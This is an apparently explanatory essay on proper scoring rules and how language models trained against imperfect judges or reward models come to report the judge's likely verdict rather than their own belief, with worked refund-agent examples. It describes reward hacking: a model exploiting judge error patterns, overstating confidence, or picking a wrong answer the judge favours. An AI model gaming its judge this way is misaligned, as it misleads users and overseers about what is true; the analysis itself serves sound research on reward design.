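# Scoring AI reports against a judge or reward model instead of the truth

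## What is a proper scoring rule, and who decides the outcome when an AI is scored?

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a stated probability and an outcome into a number. Meteorologists use scoring rules to grade forecasts, and economists use them to get people to reveal what they believe. A scoring rule is *proper* if forecasters maximize their expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. Researchers now apply the same formulas to language models, which can state how likely their answers are to be right. But the "outcome" in the formula is then often a judge's decision about whether the answer is acceptable, and the judge may be wrong.

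### Paying a weather forecaster

Suppose an employer asks a forecaster for the probability q of rain the next day and pays her 1 − (q − outcome)² dollars, where the outcome is 1 if it rains and 0 if it stays dry. She thinks the chance of rain is 0.7. If she states 0.7, she will get 0.91 dollars if it rains and 0.51 if it stays dry, so she expects 0.7 × 0.91 + 0.3 × 0.51 = 0.79 dollars on average. If she states 1, claiming to be certain of rain, she will get one dollar or nothing, and she expects only 0.70 on average.

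The table gives her expected payment for several reports under this rule (the Brier rule) and under two others.

| Stated probability of rain | Brier payment | Linear payment | Logarithmic payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| 0.7 (her credence) | 0.79 | 0.58 | −0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.66 | −0.76 |
| 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | −∞ |

Algebra shows why 0.7 is her best report. If her credence is p and she reports q, her expected Brier payment is 1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)². Her report affects only the last term, so her expected payment is highest when q = p.

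The linear payment gives her q if it rains and 1 − q if it doesn't. Her expected payment is (1 − p) + (2p − 1)q, which rises with q whenever p is above one half, so she does best in that case to report q = 1. Neyman (2024) gives a similar example in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*. A forecaster who believes there is a 70% chance of sun, 20% of cloud and 10% of rain, and who is paid the probability she gave to the actual weather, can expect 0.54 if she reports her beliefs honestly and 0.70 if she reports that sun is certain. The employer also loses information, because, as Zhang and Ding point out in *Scoring Rules*, a course text, a belief of 60% becomes a report of 100% and can't be distinguished from a belief of 95% by the report alone.

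The squared rule comes from Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) worried about forecasters "hedging" or "playing the system", since it is often easier to work out how a forecast will score than to work out the weather. His version is a penalty between 0 and 2, because he added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain". Subtracting half of that penalty from 1 gives the payment above. He tried it on ten real forecasts, covering occasions when it rained three times out of ten, and their average penalty was 0.19. Someone who knew only the overall frequency and said 0.3 every time would have averaged 0.42. The employer would pay about $0.91 a day for the real forecasts and about $0.79 for saying 0.3 every time.

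### The definition, and the logarithmic rule

In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) give the definition that most later work follows. A forecaster who believes p and reports q has an expected score of S(q, p). The scoring rule is proper if S(p, p) ≥ S(q, p) for every p and every q. It is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when q = p, so any other report lowers the expected score.

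The word "strictly" matters because a rule that is only proper can give a dishonest report the same expected score as an honest one. A flat fee that ignores the forecast is proper, since no report earns more than the honest one, but it is useless because it gives the forecaster no reason to be honest. Another example is a rule that pays 1 if the forecaster put more than half of the probability on what then happened. If her credence in an outcome is 0.7, she expects 0.7 from any report above one half, whether she says 0.51 or 0.99. Her report therefore shows which outcome she thinks is more likely, but not how sure she is.

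The other common strictly proper rule is the logarithmic one, which Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace to a 1952 paper by Good. It pays the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. The payments are never positive, but adding a constant to a rule doesn't change which report is best. (Much of the recent literature flips the sign and speaks of penalties to minimize. The content is the same.)

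The two rules differ most for extreme probabilities. Suppose one forecaster gives rain a 1% chance, another gives it 0.01%, and it rains. The Brier rule gives them scores of 0.0199 and 0.0002, which are nearly the same, while the logarithmic rule gives them −4.6 and −9.2. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who had said zero would get a score of negative infinity. Neyman recommends the logarithmic rule to anyone who needs to distinguish very low probabilities from extremely low ones.

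### Belief, truth and the event that settles the score

A proper scoring rule rewards a forecaster for reporting what she believes, but her belief can be wrong. Suppose our forecaster honestly reports a 0.7 chance of rain on a certain kind of evening, and it actually rains after only 40% of such evenings. Given her belief, 0.7 is the report she expects to earn the most. But she actually earns 0.67 dollars on average, and would have earned 0.76 by reporting 0.4. The loss of 0.09 is the square of the gap between 0.7 and 0.4. The Brier rule therefore gives her a reason to study the weather, because more accurate beliefs earn more.

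Waghmare and Ziegel describe how statisticians use scoring rules to fit models, by choosing the parameters with the best average score on past data. With enough data and a flexible enough model, a strictly proper rule moves the fitted probabilities toward the actual frequencies of the outcome, conditional on what the model can observe. Training a language model on such a score relies on the same fact.

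The scoring formula takes a report and an outcome, and somebody or something has to supply the outcome as a 1 or a 0. Gneiting and Raftery define a score as a function of the forecast and "the event or value that materializes", and in their weather examples the recorded value can be taken as the real one. Suppose instead that the employer pays according to the logbook of an observer who sleeps through light drizzle. A forecaster who knows this habit should report the probability that the observer will log rain, which on drizzly days is lower than the probability of rain. The scoring rule is still proper, but it now rewards honest forecasts of the logbook entry rather than of the weather.

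### How a language model gets its reward

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes how this works for language models. The developer gives the model a prompt, has it generate several answers, scores them, and adjusts the model's parameters to make the good answers more likely.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek published a well-known example in *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025). The company sampled 16 answers to each question and compared each answer's reward with the group's average. If 4 of the 16 are right and a right answer earns 1, the average is 0.25. Dividing each reward's difference from that average by the group's standard deviation gives each right answer a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The update then makes right answers more likely and wrong ones less likely. Nobody has to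 show the model how to solve the problem. Trained this way, one of the company's models improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition.

The report that "pays best" is the one that scores highest, and training pushes the model toward it on average. The argument doesn't assume that the model receives money or wants anything. The outside world affects each update only through the reward.

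Most rewards of this kind score an answer without a probability. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had a small model write an answer together with a confidence q. The reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared gap between q and that 1 or 0. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages, the average gap between stated confidence and the actual share of right answers was 0.03, compared with 0.37 after training on correctness alone. Accuracy was nearly the same, at 62.1% and 63.0% respectively. This method applies Brier's scheme to a language model, and like Brier, the trainers could look up the outcome.

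### Four ways to settle the score

The simplest way to decide the outcome is with an answer key. Damani and colleagues compared the model's answers to HotpotQA questions with stored answers, letter for letter. For mathematics, DeepSeek-AI had the model put its final result in a fixed place where a program could check it, and for code, it used a compiler to run the model's program against test cases. Answer keys can lead to errors too, since a letter-for-letter comparison rejects a right answer that is spelled differently, but someone set the key beforehand, usually with care.

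A later event can also determine the score, as it does for weather forecasts. The forecasting sites Good Judgment Open and Metaculus work this way, using the Brier score and logarithmic scores respectively. However, a question about next year's election gives no reward until next year.

Third, a human rater can decide the outcome by approving an answer or picking the better of two. Fourth, a model can take the rater's place. It can be a language-model judge, which is an ordinary language model instructed to grade, or a reward model, which developers train to imitate raters' judgments and then use to score another model.

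Developers turn to raters and models for two reasons. The first is that most requests have no answer key. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of grading methods, finds that rewards from answer keys fail for the vast majority of real-world tasks because no program can check whether the answer is correct. *Judging the Judges* (2026) gives medicine as an example. The second reason is that finding the truth would sometimes do damage. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) considers AI agents that act in a company's live systems, where the sure way to test whether an agent can issue a refund is to have it issue one. So a second model reads the record of what the agent did and predicts whether it succeeded.

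The other reason is cost. Large numbers of good human comparisons are expensive and slow to collect, according to *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), and Lambert estimates that the data budgets that kept open research groups out of the field were $100,000 to $1 million. A model's judgments are much cheaper, but they have different errors. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while model labels have low noise and high bias. Noise tends to average out over many answers. Bias doesn't, because it is systematic error that someone could predict from features of the question or the answer.

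A reference-free judge has the question and the answer it is grading, but no correct answer to compare with. Lambert reprints a rubric, a list of grading criteria, that would leave a judge in this position if it had nothing else. The rubric is for a request from a museum curator who wants five obscure artifacts for an exhibition. Its ten items include naming exactly five artifacts, choosing them from different cultures and periods, and conveying intrigue. Only one item mentions accuracy, and the rubric contains no facts to check the answer against. If the model has invented one of the artifacts, the judge has to detect that without help.

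DeepSeek-AI trained its model on mathematics and code without reward models because it had seen models learn to exploit them in long training runs. It did use reward models for general requests, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final training stage.

### Notation

The refund example can illustrate the symbols. An agent reports to a customer that the refund has gone through, and a judge decides from the record whether to accept that claim.

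| Symbol | Name | In the refund example |
|---|---|---|
| T | ground truth | 1 if the money really went back, 0 if not, whatever anyone decides |
| J | verdict | 1 if the judge accepts the claim, 0 if the judge rejects it |
| p | credence | the probability the agent itself gives to the refund having gone through |
| q | report | the probability the agent states |
| r | acceptance probability | the probability, given all the agent knows, that the judge will accept |
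| a | false-acceptance rate | how often the judge accepts such a claim when it is false |
| b | false-rejection rate | how often the judge rejects such a claim when it is true |

J and T nearly always match when the judge is an answer key or a later event, and so do r and p, but they can differ widely when the judge is a rater or a model. For example, after an ambiguous error message, the agent's credence in the refund may be 0.3, while the judge has a 0.8 chance of accepting it because the record reads smoothly. The customer wants to know T but the score depends on J, so we need to know when the q with the highest expected score still equals p, and what models trained on such scores actually report.

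## What report earns the most when a judge decides what is true?

The report that earns the most is the probability that the judge will accept the claim. This equals the model's credence in the claim only under special conditions, and even a judge who is right nine times out of ten may not meet them.

### The best report predicts the verdict

Take the refund agent again, and suppose that it incurs the Brier penalty (q − J)² for a report q and a verdict J. The judge accepts with probability r, so the penalty is (q − 1)² with probability r and q² with probability 1 − r, and its expected value is

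r(q − 1)² + (1 − r)q² = q² − 2rq + r = (q − r)² + r(1 − r).

The report q appears only in (q − r)², which is zero when q = r and positive otherwise. The remainder, r(1 − r), is the penalty the agent can't avoid because it can't be sure what the judge will do. Neither the truth T nor the credence p appears in the expression.

The logarithmic rule gives the same answer. The expected payment is r ln q + (1 − r) ln(1 − q), its slope in q is r/q − (1 − r)/(1 − q), and the slope is zero at q = r. So does every other strictly proper rule, because the event that settles the score is now the judge's acceptance. (The derivation assumes that the verdict doesn't depend on q. A judge who reads the stated confidence may be swayed by it.)

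Real weather records contain errors, like the sleepy observer's logbook, because rain gauges and radar are imperfect. *Forecast evaluation with imperfect observations and imperfect models* (Naveau and Bessac, 2018) states the general result that, under a proper scoring rule, no forecast can score better on average than the distribution of the recorded observations. The ranking of two forecasters can therefore depend on whether they are scored against the record or the real weather.

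### From credence to acceptance probability

How far r lies from p depends on the judge's two error rates. The judge can accept the claim in two ways. Either the claim is true, with probability p, and the judge doesn't wrongly reject it, with probability 1 − b. Or the claim is false, with probability 1 − p, and the judge wrongly accepts it, with probability a. Adding the two gives

r = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a = a + (1 − a − b)p.

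Suppose the agent's credence in the refund is 0.30, and the judge accepts 40% of false claims and rejects 5% of true ones. Then the probability that the judge accepts the claim is r = 0.40 + 0.55 × 0.30 = 0.565. The table compares the honest report of 0.30 with a report of 0.565, which predicts the judge's verdict.

| Report | Brier penalty, judge settles | Brier penalty, truth settles | Log payment, judge settles | Log payment, truth settles |
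|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 (credence) | 0.316 | 0.210 | −0.84 | −0.61 |
| 0.565 (acceptance probability) | 0.246 | 0.280 | −0.68 | −0.75 |

When the judge determines the score, an agent that reports its honest probability of 0.30 has an expected penalty 0.070 higher than if it reported 0.565, its prediction of the judge. This difference is the square of the gap between the two numbers. When the truth determines the score, reporting 0.565 instead of 0.30 raises the expected penalty by the same amount. An agent that predicts the judge tells the customer that the money is more likely than not on its way, even though the agent thinks it probably isn't.

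Machine learning researchers have long used this formula to describe training on wrong labels. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, prove it for error rates that can vary between examples. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, use it in reverse to work out how often a model is right from how often several judges approve of it.

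### Random errors

The simplest case is a judge whose error rates a and b don't depend on the question or the answer. Setting r equal to p in the formula gives a = (a + b)p. Unless the judge is perfect (a = b = 0), the honest report is therefore best at only one credence, p = a/(a + b). For the judge in the table, that credence is 0.40/0.45, or about 0.89. An agent that is 89% sure of a refund earns the most by saying so, but at any other credence it earns more by reporting a different number.

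Subtracting a/(a + b) from both sides of the formula shows the pattern:

r − a/(a + b) = (1 − a − b)(p − a/(a + b)).

The best report lies between the agent's credence and a/(a + b), and its distance from a/(a + b) is 1 − a − b times the credence's distance. With a = 0.40 and b = 0.05, that fraction is 0.55, and credences from 0 to 1 map to reports from 0.40 to 0.95. Even an agent that is certain the refund failed earns the most by reporting 0.40.

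Real judges can compress the range much more. Jain and colleagues had 14 language models judge written feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students, and compared their verdicts with those of human experts. Most of the models accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but typically caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback, so b was below 0.04 and a was above 0.75. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback. Rule-based checkers tend to make the opposite error, rejecting right answers, according to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025).

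The next table applies the formula to four judges. The second row uses round figures at the edge of the range that Jain and colleagues found, and the first and last rows are invented.

| Judge | a | b | Best report at credence 0.1 | At 0.5 | At 0.9 | Credence at which honesty pays best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errs one time in ten, either way | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Typical judge of code feedback | 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
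| Gemini 2.5 Pro, same task | 0.465 | 0.162 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Strict checker | 0 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0 |

A judge with the rates in the second row would do well on an ordinary accuracy test. About 92.5% of the feedback in the study was valid, so the judge would agree with the experts on roughly 91% of the items and accept 94% of all items, close to the true share. But a model with a credence of only 0.1 that one of its comments is valid would still score best by reporting 0.77.

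Judges that are about equally accurate can also distort reports in different directions. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a study of compressed language models for finance, compared two judges with a human grader. A DeepSeek model agreed with the human on 91.4% of verdicts and Claude Sonnet 5 on 90.0%. When they disagreed with the human, DeepSeek tended to reject answers that the human accepted, and Claude tended to do the reverse. Switching from DeepSeek to Claude raised the tested models' scores by four to fifteen points. A model with a given credence in an answer would therefore have reason to report a lower number to DeepSeek than to Claude.

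#### Why the noise doesn't cancel

A judge's random errors distort the best report because they usually don't average out, as they would in the mean reading of a thermometer that reads too high as often as too low. Accepting a false claim moves the verdict from 0 to 1, and rejecting a true claim moves it from 1 to 0. These errors cancel on average only if wrongful acceptances are exactly as likely as wrongful rejections, that is, if (1 − p)a = pb, which is the condition p = a/(a + b) again.

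Even the thermometer distorts a forecast that includes a range. Suppose the real temperature varies around its average with a standard deviation of 2 degrees, and the thermometer adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 1.5 degrees. The readings then have a standard deviation of √(4 + 2.25) = 2.5 degrees, and a forecaster scored by the logarithmic rule does best on average by stating that wider spread. The textbook *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) describes a general tendency for noise in the data used for scoring to favor more dispersed forecasts. The judge in the first row of the table, who errs equally in both directions, similarly pulls all probabilities toward one half.

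#### What survives

If the judge's error rates a and b are constant and add up to less than 1, the report r rises with the credence p, so the model still reports a higher number for claims it is more confident in. A reader who knew a and b could recover p by computing (r − a)/(1 − a − b).

If a + b is exactly 1, the best report r equals a at every credence p. This happens, for example, with a judge who accepts three quarters of true claims and three quarters of false ones. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, prove that this is the only case in which a yes-or-no substitute for the truth carries no information about it. When a + b is above 1, the verdicts are informative but reversed, so the best report falls as the credence rises. For the typical judge of code feedback, a + b is 0.79, so the best report still rises with the credence, but two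 credences 0.80 apart lead to reports only 0.17 apart.

### Errors that depend on the question

The judge's error rates can differ by kind of claim. Suppose the company handles two kinds of refund. Card refunds leave a tidy record, and the judge accepts half of the false claims about them (a = 0.5) and rejects none of the true ones (b = 0). Refunds by manual bank transfer leave a messy record, and the judge accepts only 5% of the false claims about them (a = 0.05) but rejects 35% of the true ones (b = 0.35).

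The agent has a credence of 0.3 in a certain card refund and 0.7 in a certain bank transfer. Its best reports are

- card refund: 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65
- bank transfer: 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.47.

The order has flipped, so a customer service manager who looks into the least certain refunds first would start with the wrong one. Both judgments are informative, since a + b is 0.5 for card refunds and 0.4 for transfers, so the difference between the two kinds causes the whole problem. The manager also couldn't recover the credences from the reports without knowing the judge's error rates for each kind.

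Menon and colleagues showed that if the judge is equally likely to err on a true claim and on a false one, but this error rate f changes from question to question, r is still above one half exactly when p is. No other threshold has this property, because a credence above t corresponds to an acceptance probability above t + f(1 − 2t), which depends on f unless t is one half. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.9 in its answer to a hard question, where f is 0.4, and 0.7 in its answer to an easy one, where f is 0.02. The best reports are 0.58 and 0.69. Both are still above one half, but their order is reversed, so a user who acts only on answers reported above 0.6 would discard the answer with the higher credence.

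They also describe a milder case in which the order is preserved. The judge's error rates must depend only on how uncertain the claim is, and must be highest near a credence of one half and lower toward 0 and 1. The difference between the two error rates must also meet a technical condition. They consider the assumption about uncertainty reasonable for human annotation, where people make more mistakes on hard items. It fails whenever claims that are easy for the model are hard for the judge, as in the example with f = 0.4.

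Several recent measurements suggest that the errors of language-model judges vary in predictable ways. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 models, mostly choices of the better of two answers. Two of the judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a test-retest reliability above 0.95, meaning that they gave nearly the same verdicts when asked again. But both also strongly favored answers because of their position. When pairs are shown in both orders, a fair judge would choose each position half of the time, but Qwen 3 8B chose its favorite 69% of the time. Such errors repeat, so asking the judge again doesn't remove them. Judges' performance also varied by subject. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 on MT-Bench, which records people's preferences between answers, and twentieth on JudgeBench, which has objectively correct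 labels.

A panel of judges would help if their mistakes were independent. Nine judges who each independently erred on 20% of items would produce a wrong majority only about 2% of the time. But *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a real panel of nine carried about as much information as 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, or 5.1%, when independent errors would have produced less than one. In 51% of the shared mistakes, the judges wrongly reported a contradiction, though only 16.5% of the correct labels were contradictions. A model that had noticed this pattern could predict many of the panel's errors, and r would then differ from p most on those items.

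### When a substitute for the truth is good enough

A judge's verdict is one example of a proxy, a number that stands in for the outcome in the scoring formula. In *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) studied which proxies give forecasters an incentive to report honestly on questions that take years to resolve, such as whether humans will have traveled to Mars by 2030. Their proxy can be any number between 0 and 1, and the forecaster's payment is 1 minus the squared difference between the report and the proxy.

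Their theorem states that this score is strictly proper if and only if the proxy is what they call unbiased, meaning that its expected value, given the true probability of the event, equals that probability. The proof resembles the derivation above. If the proxy X has mean m, the expected squared gap is (q − m)² plus the variance of X, so the best report is m. Honest reporting is best for every possible probability exactly when m always equals that probability. For a judge's verdict, m is r, so the condition becomes r = p.

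The condition concerns only the average, so the proxy can be wrong in every case. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.7, and the proxy is 0.6 half of the time and 0.8 the other half. The proxy never equals the probability or the outcome, which is 0 or 1. But its average is 0.7, so a forecaster who knows the probability still does best to report 0.7.

Suppose an event has probability 0.7, and the judge is a coin weighted to show 1 with probability 0.7 regardless of the outcome. The coin contradicts the outcome 42% of the time (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7), yet a forecaster scored against it has the same incentive as one scored against the outcome. The coin's error rates are a = 0.7 and b = 0.3, which sum to 1, so it is useless for finding out whether the event occurred. But a/(a + b) is 0.7, the only credence at which an honest report earns the best expected score. A judge of code feedback who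 is right 91% of the time can therefore be a worse basis for scoring probabilities than a coin that is right 58% of the time. However, the coin has to be weighted correctly for each question, and people who need a forecast usually don't know the right weight.

#### Rounding and calibration

The theorem implies that a judge who only answers yes or no can lead the agent to overstate its confidence, even if the judge reasons flawlessly. Such a judge, given the same evidence as the agent, might reach the same credence of 0.7. If the judge accepts every claim that is more likely true than not, the verdict is certain to be 1, so r = 1 and the agent should report 1. The agent should also report 1 when they share a credence of 0.55 or 0.95, so its reports no longer show how sure it is, as with the linear payment. The judge's unrounded credence would have been an unbiased proxy, but rounding it to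 a verdict made it biased.

Some developers use a judge that returns a probability. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) built one that estimates whether a solution to a mathematics problem is correct without seeing the reference answer. They adjusted it with 1,024 labeled solutions and aimed for calibration, which means that about 80% of the solutions given a probability of 0.8 should be correct. Calibration is a weaker property than being unbiased in the theorem's sense. As they note, a judge is perfectly calibrated if it gives every solution the same probability, equal to the overall share of correct solutions. If that share is 60%, a model scored against this judge by the squared rule gets its best score by reporting 0.6 for every solution, including those it can identify as correct.

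Their own judge was far more informative than that, but its errors still depended on the kind of problem. On problems that the model in training mostly failed, the judge gave solutions an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, while only 17% were. If a squared score for stated confidence used such a judge's probabilities in place of the truth, a model that could recognize these hard problems would earn more by overstating its confidence on them by an average of 0.11.

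#### The Good Judgment test

Witkowski and colleagues tested a proxy on data from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament about world politics. The data included 5,728 forecasts by 426 forecasters on 98 questions from 2013 and 2014. The proxy for each question was the average of everyone's forecasts, pushed away from one half. With their formula, an average of 0.70 becomes 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 0.84. They push the average because each forecaster has only part of the evidence. If two people each have a separate reason to say 0.68, someone who knew both reasons would often give a higher probability.

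They then tested whether scores against this proxy could identify the better of two forecasters. For the 210 pairs with at least 60 questions in common, they repeatedly drew two separate sets of 30 questions. They used the actual outcomes to choose a winner on the first set, then chose a winner on the second set twice, once using the outcomes and once using the proxy. The winner chosen using the outcomes matched the first set's winner 71% of the time, and the winner chosen using the proxy matched it 65% of the time. Even a perfect method would have scored below 100%, because 30 questions aren't enough to identify the better forecaster reliably. After adjusting for this, they estimated that scoring by outcomes identified the better forecaster 82% of the time and scoring by the proxy 73%.

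With four questions or fewer, the proxy did slightly better than the outcomes. A proxy can be less noisy than the event. In the example with 0.6 and 0.8, its variance is 0.01, compared with 0.21 for the outcome. With more questions, the noise matters less and the proxy's bias begins to show. The proxy's performance seemed to settle at a lower level, which Witkowski and colleagues took as a sign that the proxy wasn't perfectly unbiased.

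Later work supports using such proxies to find good forecasters. Wang, Liu and Chen (2019), in *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, ranked the participants in 14 sets of human forecasts by five scores that need no outcomes, including the proxy score. Averaging only the top-ranked people's forecasts gave more consistently accurate predictions than four existing methods of combining everyone's forecasts. *Psychometric Measurement of Forecasters Using the Wisdom of Crowds*, a study with 894 participants, also found that comparing people with the crowd measured their skill more efficiently than comparing them with outcomes.

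The tournament test, however, was about measuring accuracy, not incentives. It applied the proxy to forecasts that people had already made, so it can't show what they would have done if their pay had depended on the proxy. Witkowski and colleagues left that question for later experiments.

### What changes when the reporter knows the judge

They remarked that a strategic forecaster could exploit a biased proxy only by knowing its bias, which they thought perhaps unlikely. This is plausible for people who answer a few dozen questions about world politics. Someone who suspects that the crowd is off, but can't tell in which direction, can do no better than to report her own belief.

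In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) divided forecasters into groups and rewarded each forecaster for coming close to the median forecast of another group. In a randomized experiment, these forecasters were as accurate as forecasters scored on real outcomes, and both were more accurate than a control group with neither incentive. Predicting a judge can therefore be a good way to find the truth. It works when the forecaster expects the judges to be well informed and cannot predict their errors.

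A model in training may receive many thousands of verdicts from the same judge, so it doesn't need a theory of the judge's mistakes. If reports near r earn more than reports near p, the updates favor those near r, as long as the model can detect the features that the judge's errors depend on.

The table uses the two refunds to show how an agent's best reports and their penalties change as it learns more about the judge. The penalties are averaged over the two claims. The agent's training would measure the third column of numbers, and the customer cares about the last.

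| What the agent knows about the judge | Card refund (credence 0.3) | Bank transfer (credence 0.7) | Penalty, judge settles | Penalty, truth settles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and treats the judge as always right | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.326 | 0.210 |
| Only the averages of the error rates (0.275 and 0.175) | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.278 | 0.221 |
| The error rates for each kind of refund | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.238 | 0.298 |
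| The verdict on each record | 1 or 0 | 1 or 0 | 0 | 0.305 |

As the agent learns more about the judge, its score improves but its reports become less accurate. They lose the most accuracy when it learns to tell the two kinds of refund apart. The last row is plausible if the judge always gives the same verdict on the same record, because an agent that could run a copy of the judge would know the verdict in advance.

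Karger and colleagues name two situations in which their own method would reward people for departing from their beliefs. In the first, a forecaster expects the others to be biased, for example too optimistic about pandemics, and adjusts her forecast to match. The researchers counter this by recruiting forecasters with strong track records. In the second, she has information the others lack. If she has read an article in a language nobody else in the tournament understands, the method rewards her for ignoring it, because it will not affect the others' forecasts. The researchers' remedy is to use large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of discovering the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

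A single judge who sees less than the model offers no such protection. Suppose the model is 90% sure of a refund, then sees an error message that is missing from the judge's copy of the record, and its credence drops to 30%. The judge is still as likely to accept the claim as before, so the report that earns the most doesn't change.

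## How does a judged score change which answer a model gives and when it abstains?

The refund agent had a single claim and chose only the number to attach to it. Most models also choose what to claim and whether to answer at all. A judged score favors the answer the judge is most likely to accept, which may not be the one most likely to be true. It also favors "I don't know" whenever the judge will probably reject the answer, even if the model is certain the answer is right.

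### Rewarding an answer and a confidence together

Damani and colleagues' method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one, then subtracts the Brier penalty for the stated confidence q. When q is 0.8, a right answer scores 0.96 and a wrong one scores −0.64.

This reward might seem to have a loophole, since a model could avoid the penalty by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating a confidence of zero. A theorem in the same work rules this out. Suppose an answer is right with probability p. It earns p on average for correctness, and its expected penalty is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), as derived earlier for the Brier rule. The total is

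p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)².

For any answer, the best confidence is q = p, which earns p². Since p² rises with p, the model scores highest by giving the answer most likely to be right. A deliberately wrong answer earns at most 0, while a guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.09 if the model reports 30% confidence.

The theorem applies only when the penalty is small enough compared with the reward for a right answer. At a low confidence q, a right answer incurs a larger penalty than a wrong one. With the squared penalty, the difference is 1 − 2q, which never exceeds the one point for being right. With the logarithmic penalty, the difference grows without limit as q approaches zero. An honest guess with a 10% chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.10 − 0.33 = −0.23, so the model would do better to write nonsense with a confidence near zero, which scores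 about zero.

Damani and colleagues used a new reward to train a 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, after removing none, one or both of the passages needed to answer each question. On six other sets of questions, the average gap between the model's confidence and its share of right answers was 0.21, compared with 0.46 after training on correctness alone and 0.40 before any training. When they trained on mathematics instead, the gap on mathematics problems was 0.10, compared with 0.26 for correctness alone, and accuracy was nearly the same. The reward mattered much more than the instructions, since prompting the correctness-trained model to analyze its own uncertainty lowered its gap on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. Even the model trained on the new reward sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that contradicted each other.

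### Rewards that make giving up pay

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, extended the theorem to reward functions in which the score for a right answer can depend on the stated confidence. They worked out which of these functions encourage both honest confidence and a real attempt at the question, then trained small models on some that do and some that don't.

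When a model with 3 billion parameters was trained on the Brier penalty alone, with no reward for correct answers, its accuracy fell to almost zero on all four sets of questions. By the end of training, such a model might answer "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, which incurs no penalty.

Doubling the squared penalty while keeping the point for a right answer changes the expected reward for an honest attempt to 2p² − p, where p is the model's chance of being right. This is negative whenever p is below one half, so the model should give up on questions it will probably get wrong. On HotpotQA questions with both relevant passages present, accuracy was 53%, compared with 63% after training on correctness alone. With both passages missing, it was 10% instead of 21%. The model seemed to give up selectively on the harder questions. With the original penalty, accuracy stayed within about a percentage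 point of correctness-only training on all these questions.

*RL-ARC* (2026) has the model also report its confidence in the reasoning that led to its answer. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reads the confidence directly from the model instead of having it write a number.

### Replacing "correct" with "accepted"

The proof by Damani and colleagues holds for any yes-or-no signal of correctness, even an inaccurate one. If a judge supplies the signal, the probability r that the judge accepts the answer replaces p, the probability that the answer is correct. The expected reward is then r² − (q − r)², where q is the model's stated confidence. The model maximizes this by choosing the answer with the highest r and stating r as its confidence, which gives an expected reward of r².

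Suppose a customer asks why a refund is late, and the agent has two possible explanations. Answer A is that the bank returned the money because the account had changed. The agent gives this a 0.7 chance of being true, but the judge seldom sees such cases and accepts the answer with probability 0.4. Answer B is that refunds normally take ten business days. It has only a 0.2 chance of being true, but it sounds familiar, and the judge accepts it with probability 0.9. The table gives the expected reward for each answer at two confidence levels.

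| Answer and stated confidence | Reward, judge settles | Reward, truth settles |
|---|---|---|
| A at 0.7 (credence) | 0.07 | 0.49 |
| A at 0.4 (acceptance probability) | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| B at 0.2 (credence) | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| B at 0.9 (acceptance probability) | 0.81 | −0.45 |

The two columns rank the four responses in opposite orders. The judge's score is highest for B at 0.9, which is the worst of the four for the customer. Scored against the truth, it earns less than 0, the score for nonsense given with zero confidence.

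B, the wrong answer, would get the higher average reward even without the confidence term, because a reward of 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection averages r, the probability of acceptance, which is higher for B. The calibration reward also leads the model to report 0.9 confidence in B.

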